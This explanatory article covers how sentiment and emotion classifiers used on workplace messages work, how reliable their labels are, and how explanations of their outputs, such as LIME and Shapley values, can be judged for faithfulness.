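# Explaining sentiment and emotion classifiers used on workplace messages

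## What the classifiers do and what an explanation of them can answer

Sentiment analysis automatically sorts text by the attitude it expresses. The simplest programs label each message positive, negative or neutral. Some products add finer steps, such as "very negative", or a "mixed" label for text containing both praise and complaint. Emotion classification works the same way with a longer list of labels, such as anger, joy, sadness and surprise. The lists vary widely. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses 27 emotions plus neutral, while Perceptyx, an employee survey company, sorts comments into five "intents" that run from "Approval/Praise" to "Angry/Unfair".

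Employers run such classifiers over email, chat, posts on internal networks and free-text survey answers, usually for early warning. In *Sentiment Analysis Tools in Software Engineering*, Obaidi, Nagel and colleagues (2025) reviewed 106 papers on software teams and argue for the tools on the grounds that project managers need to notice a bad mood in time to step in. People who have to act on a label, or are affected by one, will want to know the reason for it.

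Many colleagues would hear irritation in the invented message "Still waiting on the numbers I asked for twice. Thanks in advance", even though it contains no insult or word for a feeling and ends with thanks. A classifier might label it negative and show the reason "flagged because it says 'still waiting'" beside the label. Whether that reason is true depends on how the classifier works, and workplace products use three quite different kinds.

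### Word lists, fine-tuned models and prompted models

The first sentiment classifiers used word lists. *Towards Trustworthy Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering* (2025) traces the development of tools for software teams from dictionaries such as SentiStrength-SE, through trained models, to large language models. A word-list classifier looks up each word's score in a table and combines the scores by fixed arithmetic. Qualtrics' *Sentiment (Discover)*, the manual page for a customer-feedback product, gives the full calculation for one such classifier. Words score from −5 to +5. "Very" moves a word's score one point further from zero, "slightly" moves it one point closer, and "nothing" flips its sign. Exception rules handle idioms such as "to die for". When a sentence has several positive words, the program starts from the highest score, then adds 0.5 for each further word at that score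 and 0.25 for each word one level below, halving the amount with each lower level. A hotel room that is "clean" (+3), "very spacious" (+3), "nicely" decorated (+2) and "inexpensive" (+1) therefore gets 3 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 3.875. Negative words subtract from the score in the same way.

If such a list gave "waiting" −2 and "thanks" +2 (invented scores), the first sentence of the reminder would score negative and the second positive, and Qualtrics' reports would count the message under both headings. The word "twice", which a human reader might find the sharpest in the message, would not affect the score. The sum of the word scores explains the label from this kind of classifier, so the product can simply highlight the words that scored. According to the same manual, however, a customer can switch on a machine-learning model that replaces the rules. Highlights drawn from the word list would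 then no longer explain the label, because the word scores would no longer decide it.

The replacement is usually a fine-tuned language model, a neural network trained first on a large body of general text and then on labeled examples. It uses millions of learned numerical weights instead of a table of scores, so each word's effect depends on the words around it. Perceptyx trains a set of such models on four public datasets and averages their predictions to label each sentence of a survey comment. Qualtrics' *New Text iQ machine learning models deliver industry leading accuracy* describes a model that takes in the survey question along with the answer. The one-word answer "Service" is positive after "What did we do well?" and negative after "What can we improve?" Highlighting words in the answer cannot explain that difference, because the answer is the same both times.

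A prompted large language model needs no training on labelled messages. As Alfayez and Binkhonain (2026) describe in *Sentiment analysis for software engineering*, the prompt contains the text and a plain-language instruction on how to classify it, and the model generates the label as its reply. They found that, on software teams' text, the best methods without task training can match fine-tuned models. Enate, which sells software for handling service requests, uses a model it calls "GPT‑4.0 mini" on incoming emails. The classifier receives only the body of the latest message, without the subject line or signature, and defaults to neutral. A negative label requires clear frustration, criticism or dissatisfaction; politeness and urgency are neutral unless emotion accompanies them. Under that policy, the reminder about the numbers could be labelled negative or neutral, depending on whether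 "asked for twice" amounts to clear frustration, which the policy leaves to the model. Enate also states that the system does no keyword matching, so a keyword shown as the reason for a label would need other evidence to support it.

### From inbox to dashboard

A message's label usually feeds into further steps, and *Managing Emotion In The Workplace* (2024) describes the full process in unusual detail for a system running on the internal chat of a Taiwanese company with around 100 employees. The system used naive Bayes, an older kind of trained classifier that multiplies together a probability for each word as if the words occurred independently. To get training labels, the researchers sent the company's messages to Google's commercial sentiment service. They kept 10,000 messages that Google scored as strongly positive and 10,000 that it scored as clearly negative, and left out the ambiguous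 ones. The classifier agreed with these labels about 74% of the time. It was therefore trained to reproduce the output of Google's classifier, using a sample without the guarded, in-between messages that make up much of office correspondence.

In use, the system scores a day of each person's messages together because single messages can mislead, as in the researchers' example of "You are in trouble" said as a joke. The employee sees one of five levels. Every midnight the software reviews the past two weeks, and if at least 80% of a person's scores fall in the lowest fifth of the scale, it notifies the supervisor or the human resources department. Senior managers settled on two weeks in discussion because they feared that a shorter window would be intrusive and that a longer one would let people resign before the alert. An employee who asks why an alert went out needs to be told about these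 thresholds as well as any words that affected the scores.

Many products report only on groups. Microsoft's *Sentiment and theme analysis in Viva Engage* describes percentages of positive, neutral and negative posts across a company's internal network. The feature shows no individual messages, and it gives no network-wide result unless there are at least 20 people and five different writers. Workvivo, another internal network, takes its labels from Amazon's Comprehend service and subtracts the percentage of negative items from the percentage of positive ones. If 45 of 100 comments are positive and 20 are negative, the score is 25, which Workvivo calls "Positive". If the classifier labelled ten of the neutral comments negative instead, as it might with borderline polite reminders, the score would drop to 15, which is "Neutral".

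Group reporting and individual flags can also come from one supplier. Field's CNBC report, *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI*, describes Aware, a company that analyses Slack and Teams messages for large employers. Its chief executive, Jeff Schumann, told Field that the sentiment tool cannot name employees, but that a separate investigation tool can, for risks the client has chosen in advance. In the investigation tool, clients can combine the AI models with rules that flag particular phrases, so a phrase on an investigator's screen may have been flagged by a rule rather than by a model.

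### Four questions that get confused

A manager who sees "negative" beside the reminder and asks "why?" could mean any of four things:

- Why did the classifier give this label?
- Does the label fit the message?
- What did the writer feel?
- Why has the team's mood changed?

An explanation of the classifier answers only the question about the classifier. Anyone with access to the classifier can investigate that question by changing the message and running it again, without needing to interview the writer.

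Readers judge whether a label fits, and they don't always agree. According to Aware's data scientists, people disagree about the sentiment of a message about 15% of the time, a figure published in *Slack Sentiment Analysis*, a page from Mimecast, which now owns Aware. Alfayez and Binkhonain traced most errors on software teams' text to subjective labelling and to "polar facts", statements of fact that happen to be good or bad news. "Still waiting on the numbers" is close to a polar fact. Messages are harder to label when the writer is restrained. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) includes a scenario in which a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as "immature" and the junior replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models chose "grievance" where the answer key had aversion or dissatisfaction. Even a perfect explanation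 of how a model arrived at "grievance" would not make the label more accurate.

Classifiers' labels are an even less reliable guide to what the writer felt. Li and colleagues asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then had strangers and five large language models label the same posts. On macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false labels and averages over the emotions, the models reached 0.40. Strangers who shared the author's age group, gender and race reached 0.32, and strangers who differed on at least two of these reached 0.28. The posts were not workplace messages, more than half included images, the 28 labels made the task hard, and the models date from 2024. *REFLECT* (2026) came closer by training on people's outgoing text messages and the senders' own emotion ratings. Its best model's predictions correlated with those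 ratings at 0.58, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unaccounted for.

Vendors can sound more confident. In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at Qualtrics, says that large language models can now detect how people feel about an issue, how strongly, and with what intention. He offers no measurements. The results from Li and colleagues are a reason to treat such output as a description of the text.

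The cause of a change in mood may not be in the messages. Green (2026), in *Employee listening*, reported in October that software scoring Slack messages and email can detect when a team's tone worsens, but gives no way to tell whether the cause is the workload, a manager or a reorganisation. Keyia Burton, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, concluded from this that employers still have to ask people directly. Robin Erickson of The Conference Board, a business research group, likewise told Green that such data can show a pattern without the reason for it. Schumann had claimed more for Aware, telling Field that when sentiment jumps at a bank, the technology could identify what employees were talking about. The two claims are compatible, because software can find the topic that newly negative messages share, but that topic may not reveal the cause. For example, people may complain about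 late numbers because half the finance team has left, and never mention the departures. Dashboard scores can also change when nothing has happened in the team, if the supplier has replaced the classifier.

The claim that "the team is frustrated because of late numbers" needs evidence about the team, and the words an explanation highlights cannot supply it. This limit is not a defect in explanations of classifiers.

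### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper, introduced the standard vocabulary for what an explanation can answer. It distinguishes two properties that earlier work had often conflated. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. "Flagged because it says 'still waiting'" is highly plausible, since a human reader might well give the same reason, but it is faithful only if those words influenced the classifier's output. If the classifier had instead learned an accidental pattern in its training data and was relying on the word "numbers", a faithful explanation would cite "numbers". That would look absurd, but it would be more useful than the plausible explanation because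 it would expose the fault.

Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness because if people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also exclude correct labels from such tests, because a method has to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes. They don't accept better decisions by users as proof of faithfulness either. They give the example of a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight gave a false account of the model.

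A product may have a keyword rule layer, a set of phrase rules that runs separately from the classifier and supplies the reason shown on the screen. Its reasons will nearly always be plausible, because people wrote the rules. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a check from Adebayo and colleagues (2018): if a method's explanations stay the same after someone scrambles the model's weights, they explain nothing about the model. The rule layer would fail this check, because it matches phrases in the message and would still show "still waiting" whatever had happened to the classifier.

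*Fidelity* is a narrower notion, for explanations that can themselves produce labels, such as a rule list or a decision tree. It is the share of messages on which the explanation gives the same label as the classifier. The rule "if a message contains 'still waiting', label it negative" matches the classifier's label for the invented reminder, though the classifier may have relied on "asked for twice" instead. Some papers use "fidelity" for faithfulness, so anyone reading a vendor's fidelity figure should check what the vendor counted.

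Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation gives the reason for one output, such as that this message was labelled "negative" because of these words. A *global* explanation describes the classifier's general behaviour, such as that messages with these words are labelled "negative". The sentence on the screen is local, but a manager who sees it a few times will probably take it as a general rule. That rule is a much stronger claim, and a message like "Still waiting for my coffee, all good here" may be a counterexample.

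### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests of faithfulness then in use relied on three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. The second is that a model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning on them is similar. If changing "numbers" to "figures" doesn't change the label but shifts the explanation from "still waiting" to "thanks", the explanation fails. The third is that some words matter more than others and that each contributes independently, which is the justification for tests that delete words to see what happens. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this third assumption, and the reminder shows a possible reason, since "Thanks in advance" is courteous by itself but sour after "asked for twice".

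Researchers have mostly used these assumptions to show that methods are unfaithful, which takes only one counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is unproductive. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information and must differ from the computation on some inputs. Every method will therefore eventually fail a yes-or-no test, so the test can't help anyone choose between methods. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest grading how faithful a method is for a given model and task, since it might work well for sentiment in film reviews and badly for question answering. They also suggest grading it by region of the input space, down to groups of similar inputs or a single input.

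For workplace messages, it is important to grade an explanation's faithfulness separately for each kind of message. A phrase rule could match the classifier's behavior on blunt complaints but fail on polite reminders, and an average over all messages would hide the failure. Writers of polite reminders are also the most likely to dispute the label. One risk of the graded view is that suppliers can define "sufficiently faithful" to suit themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg left how to measure it as an open challenge.

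How to measure an explanation's faithfulness is still partly an open question. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. An invented example shows how two of them can disagree. The classifier gives the reminder a 0.80 probability of being negative. Deleting "still waiting" lowers the probability only to 0.70, while deleting "asked for twice" lowers it to 0.40, so "asked for twice" is the better explanation by the deletion measure. The other measure keeps only the chosen words. "Still waiting" alone yields 0.78 and "asked for twice" alone yields 0.50, so "still waiting" is better by that measure.

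Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measure must suit the claim in the explanation and what people will use it for. An employee who reads "flagged because it says 'still waiting'" will reasonably conclude that the message would not have been flagged without those two words. Deleting the words tests that conclusion, which is false according to these numbers.

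## Checking the classifier on workplace messages first

A faithful explanation can make a bad classifier look better than it is. Suppose a classifier trained on product reviews has learned to treat "error" as negative, and an employer runs it on a software team's chat. In this invented example, the classifier labels 98 of 100 messages containing the word as negative. Colleagues would call only 30 of the 100 negative, because most are like "Found the error, fix is live". The explanation "flagged because it contains 'error'" is faithful, and the rule "if a message contains 'error', label it negative" has 98% fidelity on these messages. Yet about 70% of the negative labels are wrong, and few managers would look for the problem because the rule looks so neat.

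Anyone building or judging an explanation first needs to know how often the classifier's labels are right and which labels it gets wrong. This requires a sample of the employer's own messages, several people to label them, a measure of how well those people agree, and a separate score for the classifier on each label.

### Labelling a local sample

The sample should come from the channel where the product will run and use the units the classifier scores, whether those are sentences, messages or whole days. Random sampling is the safe default, but it yields few negative messages. If one message in twenty is negative, a random sample of 400 will contain about 20 negative ones. If the classifier finds 10 of them, its true hit rate could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%. A second sample, drawn only from messages the classifier has flagged, can show with little extra work how many flags are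 false, as long as the two samples aren't pooled.

Letting another program choose the messages is riskier. For *A German Gold-Standard Dataset for Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering* (2025), Obaidi, Herrmann and colleagues collected posts from a forum for Android developers. To balance the dataset, they took the 2,000 posts that GerVADER, a word-list program, ranked highest for each of positive, neutral and negative. People then labelled only 527 posts in the whole collection as negative, so at least 1,400 of the 2,000 posts GerVADER ranked most negative were not negative to human readers.

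Their labelling procedure is a good one to follow, though. Computer science students studied a written guideline, practised on 20 posts, labelled 100 more, and met to compare results before labelling the rest. Three people labelled each post. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the emotion labels, kappa was 0.36 on the first 100 posts and 0.71 on the full set.

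Much of the early disagreement came from students imagining how they would feel in the writer's place. One post complained of constant error messages and ended "so how am I supposed to do it now?" Two students chose sadness and the third chose fear. The group decided to label an emotion only when the wording explicitly expressed one, which made that post neutral. The same guideline would probably make "Still waiting on the numbers I asked for twice" neutral too. An employer that wants to catch implied frustration needs a different guideline and should expect its labelers to agree less often.

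Under the explicit-wording policy, the three students chose fear, sadness and anger for one post, then settled on sadness because the writer had said "too bad". When human labels follow signal words, a classifier that only spots those words, as keyword rules do, will score well, and the test cannot show that it does nothing more.

The agreement check also needs a separate figure for each label. The students agreed on whether a post expressed fear 99.5% of the time, but kappa for fear was 0.34. Eight of the 5,949 posts received that label, so it was easy to agree that fear was absent. When the researchers grouped the emotions into positive, neutral and negative, kappa was 0.81 for positive and 0.59 for negative, the label that most employers buy these products to find. The students were all men aged 20 to 25, so a more mixed workforce might agree less. *Towards Trustworthy Sentiment Analysis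 in Software Engineering* cites earlier studies in which people's agreement with a dataset's official labels fell as low as 62.5%.

### Scoring each label separately

A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still almost never recognise a complaint. On the German posts, the most accurate of four existing tools, SentiStrength_DE, matched the human label 72% of the time. About 70% of the posts were neutral, so labelling every post neutral would have done nearly as well.

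Precision and recall are more informative. Precision on the negative label is the share of messages the classifier calls negative that people also call negative. Recall is the share of messages people call negative that the classifier also calls negative. SentiStrength_DE had a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.47, so most of its negative flags were wrong and it missed about half of the negative posts.

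*Towards Trustworthy Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering* compares 14 tools on ten datasets from software development. On one set of GitHub comments, the language model BERT reached an accuracy of 0.71 but a macro F1 of 0.28. A program that always answered "neutral" would get almost exactly the same scores, because 419 of the 585 comments were neutral. BERT scored 0.94 on both measures on a set of comments from Jira, a system for tracking software tasks, so it was not a weak model in general.

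No tool in that comparison was best on every dataset. SetFit, another fine-tuned language model, led on most of them, but its accuracy ranged from 0.97 on the Jira comments to 0.74 on the difficult GitHub set. The trainable tools were also trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest, an advantage that an off-the-shelf product lacks in a new office. Writing habits differ a great deal between platforms. Thanks appeared in 57.8% of the sampled Jira comments and 2.6% of the code reviews. A classifier that learned from Jira to treat "thanks" as positive could easily misread the "Thanks in advance" at the end of an irritated reminder. The study includes a questionnaire for finding the platform most similar to a new collection of messages and the best tool for that platform, but the researchers have yet to validate it in practice, and it can't replace labelling a sample.

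The test closest to ordinary office chat comes from a German software company. Klünder, Horstmann and Karras (2020), in *Identifying the Mood of a Software Development Team by Analyzing Text-Based Communication*, exported 1,947 messages (7,070 sentences) that 65 developers had written in the chat program Zulip over five and a half months. One researcher labelled 3,778 of the sentences. Three older kinds of trained classifier then voted on each sentence, using word lists, emoticons, sentence length, formality and thousands of other features. In the best model the training procedure produced, the vote matched the researcher's label on 62.97% of 378 test sentences. The average for that model's group of candidates was 58.5%.

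Klünder and colleagues describe the classifier's performance as almost as good as a human rater's, which they put at 66%. Privacy rules allowed only one researcher to see the raw messages, so that person relabelled 200 sentences after a month and gave the same label 66% of the time. This measures one reader's consistency, not agreement between colleagues, but it does show that the classifier was learning from unreliable labels.

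The classifier correctly labelled 29 of the 95 negative sentences as negative, but labelled 64 as neutral and two as positive. It missed sentences such as "Yes, this was my mistake" and "Had understood you differently this morning", which are typical of how people at work express something unpleasant.

| Study | Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "neutral" | Precision on negative | Recall on negative |
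|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obaidi and colleagues | SentiStrength_DE (word list) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Obaidi and colleagues | GerVADER (word list) | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Obaidi and colleagues | BertDE (language model) | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Klünder and colleagues | Vote of three trained classifiers | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

GerVADER and the Zulip classifier are equally accurate but tend to make opposite errors. An explanation of a GerVADER flag will usually explain a false alarm. Most of the Zulip classifier's flags are correct, and its bigger problem is the complaints it misses, which never get an explanation.

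### Averages and borrowed training data

Suppliers often answer doubts about single labels by averaging over many messages. Some evidence supports this. Mohammad and Yang (2013), in *Tracking Sentiment in Mail*, counted emotion words in 32,045 emails from the American energy company Enron. They warned that such counts may be unreliable for a single sentence but considered them reliable for comparing large bodies of text. At the German software company, the daily average of the human labels dipped in periods the company recognised as stressful, such as before deadlines. The trend line from the classifier's labels looked similar.

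Enron's own collapse is a less encouraging case. Belay (2024), in *Network and Sentiment Analysis of Enron Emails*, scored the emails that staff had sent, using a word-list program called TextBlob. It gives "great" 0.8 and "not great" −0.4, ignores words it doesn't know, and averages the rest. The average for October 2001, when regulators began investigating the company, was 72% higher than for October 2000. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December. The monthly averages did not follow the share price either. (The percentage makes the change sound larger than it was. In spring 2001 the averages were around 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1.)

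Belay reports no comparison with hand-labelled emails, so it is unclear whether staff kept writing courteous business emails while the company failed or TextBlob misread what they wrote. Even a faithful list of the words that raised the average could not have settled this, but a few hundred labelled emails from each October could have.

A classifier can also score well on its developers' test data but poorly on text from the people it is meant for. In *Using Natural Language Processing to find Indication for Burnout with Text Classification*, Kurpicz-Briki, Merhbene and colleagues (2024) trained a German language model to recognise signs of burnout, using interviews, blogs and other testimonials, mostly from the web. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.85 on held-out texts from the same collection. The researchers then asked 17 people to describe their days in their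 own words and fill in an established burnout questionnaire. On the 66 answers, F1 fell to between 0.13 and 0.23, depending on the questionnaire score they used as the threshold for burnout.

Adding curated expressions and machine-written sentences about burnout to the training data raised F1 to between 0.51 and 0.61. This was a real improvement at the two stricter thresholds. At the loosest, where seven of the 17 people counted as burnt out, the classifier scored 0.51, while a program that flagged every answer would have scored nearly 0.6. The sample is tiny, survey answers differ from messages, and each answer was labelled with its writer's overall questionnaire result, even if it described a pleasant weekend. The size of the first drop is still a good reason to distrust an accuracy figure measured on someone else's text.

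### Emotional messages without emotion words

If a classifier depends on words such as "furious", it will do well on blunt messages but badly on guarded ones. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides a test of this with 192 short stories, each written to evoke one of eight emotions without using any word for it. In a story meant to convey rage, a man finds that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed the withdrawal form. He picks up the phone, puts it down, and picks it up again. Each story is paired with a neutral version that has the same people and objects. In the neutral version of this one, the fund has grown.

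Keeman ran the stories through a small language model fine-tuned on GoEmotions, a widely used collection of Reddit comments with emotion labels. The model identified the intended emotion 5.2% of the time, while guessing among its seven labels would give about 14%. Its errors were systematic, as it leaned towards disgust for most of the stories, whatever the intended emotion. On 90 texts that did contain emotion words, it was right 82.5% of the time.

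However, the classifier gave the emotional stories an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional at all, compared with 0.24 for their neutral counterparts. This suggests that it could detect emotion from the situation but relied heavily on emotion words to decide which emotion it was. For such a classifier, the explanation "labelled angry because it says 'furious'" may often be roughly correct. When a message contains no such word, the label must come from something else, and a keyword rule would give either no explanation or a false one.

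The gap between 5.2% and 82.5% is an imprecise measure of reliance on keywords. The 90 comparison texts came from a different collection, so they differ from the stories in more than vocabulary. There are eight intended emotions but only seven labels, so some errors are guaranteed. One psychologist wrote all the stories, in the third person, and they are more dramatic than most office correspondence. A result about averages also does not prove that a particular word produced a particular label.

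Other models may depend less on keywords. In earlier work on six larger language models, Keeman found that emotion could still be recovered from the models' internal activity when the keywords were missing, with a loss of only 1–7%. An employer can run a cleaner version of the test on its own sample. It can take messages such as "I'm frustrated that I'm still waiting for the numbers", delete "I'm frustrated that", and count how often the label changes when readers would still recognize the frustration.

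Word lists had a different problem with the same stories. VADER, a common sentiment word list, gave the rage stories a slightly positive median score and the amazement stories a clearly negative one. It was scoring words that described the situation, such as "block", "clean" and "approved", which are all common at work.

### Whose emotion a message expresses

The message "Priya is furious that the numbers are late" describes Priya's anger. A classifier that labels it angry and cites the word "furious" correctly reports how it chose the label. But if a dashboard then adds the label to the sender's record, it attributes Priya's anger to the sender.

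The CHIARO benchmark tests whether models can distinguish the emotions of different people in the same scene. In *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026) generated 1,000 one-sentence scenes, without emotion words, in which the same event pleases one person and upsets another. In one, Maya reads an acceptance email and reaches for her phone to call her mother, while Jordan, who thought they were applying as a pair, confronts her. The right answers are excitement for Maya and anger for Jordan. Three classifiers trained with GoEmotions labels had macro F1 scores between 11.8 and 29.0 out of 100. The best large language model, GPT-5.5 from April 2026, scored 67.3. The two human annotators scored 93.0, but this was measured against final answers they had agreed on themselves after discussing their differences.

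Bommana and colleagues say the classifiers failed because they couldn't assign emotions to individuals. One of them, ModernBERT-large, scored 79.6 on GoEmotions comments with the same ten emotions and only 29.0 on the scenes. But besides having two people, the scenes lack the emotion words found in the comments. The scoring also limited the classifiers to the five emotions of the correct polarity for each person, so they never had to work out that Maya was the happy one. Given how a similar classifier did on Keeman's stories, the missing emotion words may account for much of the drop.

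Training helps a model identify a particular person's emotion. A language model fine-tuned on CHIARO scenes, with that person named in the input, chose the right emotion 69.5% of the time on new scenes, and adding GoEmotions comments raised this to 73.5%. The practical check for a workplace product is to include forwarded complaints, quoted replies and messages about third parties in the local sample, and to have people label the sender's emotion separately from any other emotion in the text.

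### Readers' labels and writers' own reports

Readers supplied all the human labels for the chat, forum posts and scenes above, while the burnout study took its labels from the writers' questionnaires. A classifier can agree closely with readers and still be wrong about the writer, as Li and colleagues' study of social media posts showed. In that study, agreement between outsiders and writers, measured by kappa for each emotion, ranged from 0 to 0.45. Large language models had the same average precision as strangers from the writer's own demographic group (0.38) but higher recall (0.50 against 0.29). The models found more of the emotions the writers had reported, but the emotions they named were no more likely to be correct.

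Customer-service chat is closer to workplace messaging. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) had 179 people play customers of airlines, online shops, travel agencies and telecoms companies in 2,148 written conversations. The customers believed they were talking to a machine, but human operators wrote the replies and steered each conversation towards a good, neutral or bad ending. The participants later labelled their own emotions in their first conversation. Their labels differed notably from those of outside readers, and were closest for neutral, gratitude and anger.

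The result for neutral messages conflicts with that of Li and colleagues, who found that both people and models were poor at recognising neutral posts. The type of text may explain the difference. Neutral messages dominated the customer chats, whereas people tend to post on social media because they feel something. Office messages are probably more like the chats. If so, readers may be fairly good at telling when a colleague felt nothing much or was openly angry, and worse at recognising the disappointment and worry in between.

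A classifier's accuracy also seems to depend on how much the subject matters to the person. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared the predictions of models trained on observers' labels with speakers' ratings of their own emotions, on a scale where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means no relation. For how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was, the models scored about 0.3 overall, and 0.6 to 0.8 when the content was personally significant to the speaker. For how calm or agitated the speaker felt, they scored about 0. The study looked at people speaking, not writing at work, but the score for agitation is a reason to doubt any product that claims to detect stress.

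Training data with writers' own ratings is becoming available. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) describes an entry to a public competition that used essays and lists of feeling words by American service-industry workers. The texts were collected over several years, and each writer rated how pleasant and how intense the feeling was. The writers are employees, but people are much more open in essays about their feelings than in messages to a manager. An employer that wants its labels to describe what staff feel would have to ask volunteers to rate their own messages soon after sending them, and score the classifier against those ratings as well as against readers' labels.

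## Explaining a label by marking words or by writing out a reason

Once an employer knows how far to trust the labels, it can look into why the classifier gives them. Products usually explain a label by highlighting words in the message or by writing a sentence, such as "the sender had to ask twice".

Many highlights come from attribution methods, which score each word by how much it raised or lowered the classifier's output. The best known, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, date from 2016 and 2017, but researchers still use them on emotion classifiers. *Explainable Transformer Models for Human Emotion Recognition* (2026) applies all three to RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned here to sort short English sentences into six emotions, which it does with about 92% accuracy.

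Each method compares the classifier's output on the full message with its output when something is missing. Suppose a classifier scores "Still waiting on the numbers I asked for twice. Thanks in advance" for frustration, from 0 to 1. An analyst removes three phrases in every combination, leaves the other words in place, and gets these invented scores:

| Phrases kept | Frustration score |
|---|---|
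| None of the three | 0.10 |
| "still waiting" | 0.40 |
| "twice" | 0.20 |
| "thanks in advance" | 0.05 |
| "still waiting", "twice" | 0.80 |
| "still waiting", "thanks in advance" | 0.50 |
| "twice", "thanks in advance" | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.90 |

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates the classifier with a much simpler model that only has to work for messages close to the one in question. It takes four steps:

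1. Make many copies of the message, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which words are present. Its coefficients are the attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

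Here *f* is the classifier, *x* is the original message, *z* is an altered copy, and *z′* is a list of ones and zeros showing which words the copy kept. *D* measures the distance between the copy and the original, σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows, and Ω limits the number of words in the explanation.

Three phrases give only eight versions, so the example needs no random sampling. If every removed phrase halves a version's weight, the coefficients are 0.58 for "still waiting", 0.31 for "twice" and 0.06 for "thanks in advance". If all versions have equal weight, the coefficients are 0.51, 0.26 and 0.04. The classifier is the same in both cases, so anyone comparing two LIME explanations needs to know how each one weights the versions.

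With the halved weights, the linear model also predicts a score of −0.09 for the version without any of the phrases, where the classifier gave 0.10. A linear model can only add up separate contributions, but "still waiting" and "twice" together raise the score far more than the sum of their separate effects. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a classifier behaves this way even on texts close to the original message, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. A workplace product could show it beside the highlights.

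LIME is good at exposing crude shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The highlighted words included "Posting", part of the message header. It appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A similar check could reveal that an office classifier relies on one department's email signature.

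Random sampling adds some uncertainty. The sentences in *Explainable Transformer Models for Human Emotion Recognition* average 19 words, and a sentence of that length has over 500,000 possible copies, of which the study samples 500. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights the copies, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting the simple model introduces several sources of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. Running LIME several times on one message is an easy way to check whether it highlights the same words each time.

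### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a message, the phrases are the players and the classifier's score is the payoff. The method adds the phrases one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each addition changes the score. A phrase's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that phrase is added.

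| Order of adding | "still waiting" | "twice" | "thanks in advance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting, twice, thanks | +0.30 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| waiting, thanks, twice | +0.30 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| twice, waiting, thanks | +0.60 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| twice, thanks, waiting | +0.70 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| thanks, waiting, twice | +0.45 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| thanks, twice, waiting | +0.70 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.51** | **0.26** | **0.03** |

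The general formula gives the same averages without listing the orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the full set of phrases, *S* is any set of phrases without *i*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the phrases in *S* come before *i*. The three unrounded values add up to 0.80, the difference between the full message (0.90) and the message without the phrases (0.10).

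The 0.03 for "thanks in advance" is an average of opposite effects. By itself, the phrase lowers the score from 0.10 to 0.05, but after "still waiting" and "twice" it raises the score from 0.80 to 0.90. Giving each phrase only one number makes this one look as if it hardly matters.

A Shapley value also doesn't measure how much the score would change if the writer had left a phrase out. Deleting "still waiting" from the full message lowers the score by 0.70, from 0.90 to 0.20, but the phrase's Shapley value is 0.51.

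SHAP is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values for machine-learning models. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that only one explanation that adds up one score per feature satisfies a set of desirable properties. Computing these scores exactly soon becomes impractical as messages get longer, because a 20-word message has over a million versions with different words kept or removed. Programs therefore test a sample of versions or group words together.

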